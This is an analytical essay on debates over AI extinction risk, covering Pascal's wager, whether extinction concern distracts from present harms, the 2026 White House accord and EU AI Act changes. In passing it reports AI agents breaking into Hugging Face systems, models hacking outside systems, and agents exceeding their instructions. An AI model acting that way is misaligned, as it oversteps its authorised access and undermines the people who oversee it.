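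Even a warning sign that everyone sees may not make people act. In *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical paper about how humanity could survive powerful AI rather than about the essay in particular, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider what might lead the world to ban dangerous AI research. Decision-makers would have to believe that AI was extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighed the benefits, and then coordinate, although each would gain by continuing while others stopped.

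An accident could help with the first and last of these steps by convincing people of the danger and giving them an obvious thing to ban. Cappelen and colleagues think it would have to be large enough to alarm people, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to blame on some feature that engineers could fix. Small accidents are likely but easy to ignore, while those large enough to change policy are rarer and might do terrible harm. Cappelen and colleagues do mention the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which injured nobody but still had a large effect on the American nuclear industry. Cars, though, kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them.

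The break-in at Hugging Face clearly came from AI agents, but it was small and had an obvious fix. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and better isolation of the models it tests. These are good measures, but they make it easy to treat the incident as one company's security failure, when it might equally be evidence that capable agents tend to do things nobody asked for. People's views of AI risk before July probably determined which lesson they drew.

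The response to the 2023 pause letter is weaker evidence about whether people would act than Swoboda and colleagues suggest. They argue that labs unable to agree on a pause while profits were still limited are unlikely to agree on one when the stakes are higher. But the evidence of danger was also limited in 2023. A lab that thought GPT-4 harmless had no reason to stop, so its refusal does not show that it would ignore an actual emergency. Richards and colleagues could reply that the world had not reached a checkpoint.

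On 29 September 2026, after a run of safety failures, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu explains in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the accord makes self-regulation the official response and refers vaguely to laws that might follow.

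The signatories and the government disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some employees warned of the danger and executives failed to act on it.

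Another problem is that a company can acknowledge the risk in writing and carry on. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A warning in a prospectus is partly legal protection, so it may overstate what the company believes. Cappelen and colleagues explain that companies can carry on without anyone being stupid or dishonest, since a company that stops gives up the rewards and the risk remains because its rivals continue.

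The accord has had some practical effect. Officials from Trump's AI task force met the companies in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It will matter a great deal whether the auditors can delay a release or only write about it afterwards.

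Governments can also act faster than this. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, as Forlini (2026) described in an earlier article. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. This supports the essay, since a government saw a risk in specific models and intervened. But it was a fairly easy case, involving one country, one company and a problem that both sides thought they could fix. Permanently stopping a line of research would require rival companies and rival governments to give up something valuable at the same time, and nothing in 2026 comes close to showing that they would.

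### Richards's comparison with climate science

In the 2023 interview, Richards also explained why he would not make AI safety a priority until the evidence resembled climate science around 2000 rather than in the 1970s. He accepted that cutting emissions earlier would have made today's transition easier. But he thought that restricting industry too early would have deprived the world of many of the benefits of industrialisation, and that restricting AI now would cause a similar loss.

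Sridhar added that everyone agrees on the remedy for climate change, which is to cut emissions. Experts disagreed, however, over whether a pause on AI would even make people safer. The three researchers preferred measures that both camps could support, such as audits of AI systems, AI whose workings people can interpret, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The White House accord includes voluntary audits.

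The comparison with climate change fairly describes how evidence accumulates, but it raises a problem for an argument that relies on people acting once the evidence is in. By 2000 climate scientists had given a clear warning and broadly agreed on its meaning, yet global emissions kept rising for more than two decades. Waiting for that degree of certainty about AI would be reasonable only if the danger developed as slowly as climate change, or if people could respond much faster than they did to it.

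It is also hard to say whether AI has reached the point Richards had in mind. Climate scientists could point to rising temperatures and measured concentrations of carbon dioxide. AI risk researchers can now point to documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, which they mostly lacked in 2023, but they have no accepted way to estimate the probability of extinction from those cases. Searches turned up no statement since 2024 by Richards, Lajoie or Sridhar on whether the evidence about AI has moved beyond the stage that climate evidence had reached in the 1970s.

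## Whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms

Someone can agree that extinction by a rogue AI is unlikely and still want to prepare for it, because the loss would be so great. Richards and colleagues reply that this reasoning is a version of Pascal's wager, and that preparing would take time, money and attention away from people AI already harms.

### Pascal's wager

In a utilitarian calculation, a danger's importance is its harm multiplied by its probability. Richards and colleagues point out that if the harm is set at infinity, the product is infinite at any probability above zero, so the danger outranks every problem that would leave some people alive. They write that anyone who took Pascal's wager literally would become a monk and give up on family, community and politics.

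"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" argues that people do not set priorities by severity alone. It points out that a large asteroid could wipe out humanity, and large ones have hit before, yet governments spend fairly little on deflecting them because a strike is improbable and climate change is more pressing. The essay also argues that anyone who finds extinction by AI plausible should explain why they don't want to stop all AI research, outlaw the chips and bomb the data centres. It suggests that most AI researchers would probably refuse to support such measures, and infers that they really regard extinction as a remote possibility.

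The fact that researchers keep working on AI is weak evidence that they think the danger of extinction is remote. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. Many researchers evidently continue their work even though they don't consider the danger remote, perhaps because they expect great benefits or think that others would continue without them. Some people do call for a more limited halt, including the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence.

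Bengio answered the comparison with Pascal in July 2024, in a general reply to sceptics. He argued that a 5% chance is far larger than the tiny probabilities that make the wager absurd, and that the case for concern doesn't depend on an infinite loss, since many outcomes short of extinction would be finite and still unacceptable. Another proponent concedes in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that some arguments about the far future are Pascal's wagers, such as those that multiply septillions of future beings by a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping them. People can reason tolerably well about a one-in-10,000 chance, but not about one in a billion.

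With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000, or 80 a year if the risk is spread over a century. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million per century, so the asteroid comparison is fair if AI is roughly that dangerous. At a chance of about one in 1,100, expected deaths would match the roughly seven million officially attributed to Covid-19. Whether extinction risk deserves priority therefore depends mainly on its probability, and also on how much preventive work would reduce it, which is hard to judge for AI.

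Low spending on asteroids is also easier to defend because astronomers have found most of the kilometre-wide ones that pass near Earth, and none of those is on course to hit the planet in the next century. Nobody can make a comparable survey of future AI systems.

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that sceptics set too high a threshold for taking the risk seriously, because the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. Price was criticising an editorial in Nature that had dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about extinction. His rule has less force against Richards and colleagues, who do not propose to ignore the risk.

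### Probabilities without data

Richards would not accept the 5% figure, because it comes from the kind of poll he called "science theater" and compared to asking palaeontologists the colour of a dinosaur.

Bengio gives such polls more weight, but only about as much as he gives economists' long-term forecasts, and he does not think they are enough to drive policy alone. Price adds that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. They knew that cold could stiffen the rubber seals, and they were right. But they had designed the part, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligence.

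Byrnes offered a different example in reply to another sceptic, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, nobody could calculate the chance that the aliens would wipe out humanity, but calling it negligible would be foolish. This is a good answer to people who demand a validated model before they worry. A sceptic could reply that everyone in the story can see the fleet, whereas people still disagree about whether AI will ever have dangerous goals.

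Not knowing the probability of extinction does not make it low. In his earlier FAQ, Bengio recommended averaging over the values it might take. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the probability is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in ten. The average is about 1%, or 80 million expected deaths, and nearly all of it comes from the estimate this person thinks is probably wrong. Richards could object that the 10% is also a guess. But getting a very low average requires being very sure that the pessimists are wrong, and the evidence for that is as weak as the evidence that they are right.

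In 2010, palaeontologists worked out the colours of a few dinosaurs from microscopic pigment structures in fossil feathers. Until then, ignorance of the colours was a good reason both to distrust a poll about them and to fund research.

### The distraction argument

The second argument is that concern about extinction would displace attention to present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and academics can study only so many problems. People also take cues from one another about what to notice, so public attention gathers on a few subjects. Richards and colleagues therefore reject the suggestion that everything can be a priority at once. They also claim that putting extinction first may weaken efforts against known harms, but that "the converse is not true".

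The clearest example in "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Limits on releasing such models make sense to someone who fears an autonomous AI spreading beyond human control, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies monopolise it. Another example is a questionnaire that asks researchers how their work might contribute to existential risk. Answering it could leave them less time to ask whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.

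In the September 2023 interview, Richards predicted that a politician who hears a long list of dangers will remember only a few, and that extinction will always be one of them. It would then displace a warning that current models are biased and unfit for mortgage decisions. He and his colleagues also worried that talk of superhuman machines makes today's models sound better than they are, which may encourage companies to use them where they fail.

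The open-source example describes a real conflict, and Bengio calls the question of whether to release models openly painful. In 2024 he thought that open release probably helped safety more than it hurt it, because it let academics study the models, but he expected this to change as the models became more capable. He wanted democratic governments rather than chief executives to decide which models should be released openly.

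The asymmetry is harder to defend. Some work on present harms does reduce larger dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. But a regulator who spends the year on copyright has less time to ask whether an AI agent might escape its developer's control. The asymmetry, like the rest of the argument, therefore holds only if extinction is very improbable.

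### AI ethics and AI safety

The argument is also part of a quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. Those in ethics mostly study harms from existing systems, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy, while those in safety mostly study how very capable systems might escape control. Richards and colleagues regret the split and criticise both sides. They note that leading figures in AI ethics had not signed either of the 2023 letters.

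In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Häggström, a mathematician, says his heart is mostly with AI safety, so he may notice complaints from AI ethics more readily. A group that considers the other's subject imaginary also has more reason to resent the attention it gets, which helps explain the imbalance.

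Mitchell argued in a public debate with Bengio in June 2023 that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. Byrnes replied that by this logic any problem distracts from every other, so climate change would be a distraction from obesity, and obesity from the attack on the US Capitol. When he meets someone who works on nuclear disarmament, he wants to thank them, not tell them to work on AI. Bengio gives much the same answer to people who have asked him to stop discussing catastrophe, saying that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of children in forced labour.

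These comparisons are too easy, because obesity and climate change have separate ministries, experts and budgets, while the same committee often has to divide its time between bias and rogue AI. One reader objected to Byrnes that a government would be wrong to spend billions rescuing one man from Mars while neglecting cheaper ways to save lives. Byrnes accepts that such trade-offs exist. In his 2022 reply to Richards's podcast interview, he had already written that a person who gives a tenth of their income to one cause cannot give the same money to another. But choosing well between causes means estimating how much good each would do, and he doubted that Richards had reached his view that way. He imagined Richards replying that the chance of disaster is minuscule, and answered that this was what they actually disagreed about.

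Byrnes is right that the probability matters most, but Richards and colleagues also claim as a matter of fact that concern about extinction takes attention from other harms. Häggström explains that if extinction risk and AI ethics share a fixed amount of attention, more for one means less for the other. But he adds that alarm about extinction might also make people pay more attention to AI in general, and some of that attention could go to AI ethics.

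### The evidence on attention

In December 2023, after the two open letters had made extinction a news story, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for evidence that concern about extinction was drawing attention from present harms. He credited Richards and colleagues with at least proposing a mechanism, unlike most people who made the argument. His main policy evidence against the argument was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit was evidence for it, since three of the summit's four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers.

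Grunewald also analysed Google searches from January 2022 onwards. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The Ford Foundation also increased its funding of the league, giving it $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

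He rightly called each kind of evidence weak. Interest in all AI topics was rising after ChatGPT, so ethics groups might have gained even more without the talk of extinction. He tried to allow for this in his statistical model, but it relied on assumptions that he admitted were false. Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so money awarded in August is poor evidence about a change in mood that began in March.

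An experiment can address the first problem. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, all participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

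The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still considered more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. The only result that favours the distraction argument came from the second experiment, where ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The fall was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

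This result is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about attention, because people can rate two dangers as serious on separate scales without choosing between them, as a legislator with limited time must. Participants also saw a handful of headlines once, which is unlike months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

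Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy debates, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians steer legislation the same way. They find little support for any of them. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They concede some trade-offs, since a regulator concerned with bias might put effort into cleaning training data, which would do little against a rogue AI.

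Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion implies. It relies heavily on Grunewald's review and a few American examples. Three of the four effects also concern companies and hype, whereas Richards and colleagues worry mainly about the limited attention of regulators and researchers. Richards's prediction was about how legislators or funders divide their time after a briefing on extinction, and nobody seems to have measured that.

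### The policy record in 2025 and 2026

Without such a study, the best evidence is what governments have done. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee in Britain considered the subject and concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. So at least some politicians can consider the risk of extinction and still give priority to other concerns.

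In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes. In autumn 2025 he signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and, two weeks later, another to protect users of companion chatbots, including children. Legislating on catastrophic risk does not seem to have prevented California from legislating on present harms, or the reverse. At the federal level, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, removing both its measures against bias and those on dangerous models.

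The European Union provides the most detailed test. In early 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make nude images of real people without their consent. After a global outcry, EU legislators agreed in May to ban AI systems that produce such images (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The EU had responded to a present harm with an enforceable law in under a year, at a time when warnings about extinction were common.

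The same amendment postponed protections against less visible harms. Duties for AI used in hiring, education, border control and similar areas will apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and duties for AI built into products such as lifts and toys will apply from August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses, which is very close to Richards's example of mortgages.

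Stronger oversight of general-purpose models, the kind that people worried about extinction care about most, began on schedule in August 2026, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). A supporter of the distraction argument might see a pattern in this, because the duties that protect job applicants and borrowers did not begin on schedule.

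But officials gave other reasons for the delay. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the delay as a way to help European businesses compete and to give technical standards time to catch up. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the amendment through parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are reducing red tape", according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Official reasons can be incomplete, but none of these suggests that fear of extinction had used up legislators' time. Commercial pressure is the more likely cause, and it works against both camps. Bengio made this point in 2024, when he urged everyone who wanted effective regulation to unite against the industry's lobbying.

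### Measures both camps could support

The Mila researchers hoped the two camps would take their three shared proposals to politicians together. One was a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Sridhar thought people understood the danger of these weapons much better than the danger of rogue AI, and could address it with less risk of making things worse. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against these weapons for years.

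Another proposal was to require AI systems whose workings people can interpret. A bank customer could then learn why a model rejected their loan application, and a safety researcher could check whether a model had hidden aims. This is harder to legislate than a ban because nobody can yet reliably explain how the largest models work. A strict requirement would keep those models off the market. Some people in both camps would welcome that, but it would alarm most companies.

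Their remaining proposal, audits, has made the most progress, because the leading American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An audit can check for both bias against job applicants and agents that exceed their instructions. But these need different tests and often different experts, so an auditor with a fixed budget has to decide how much time to give each.
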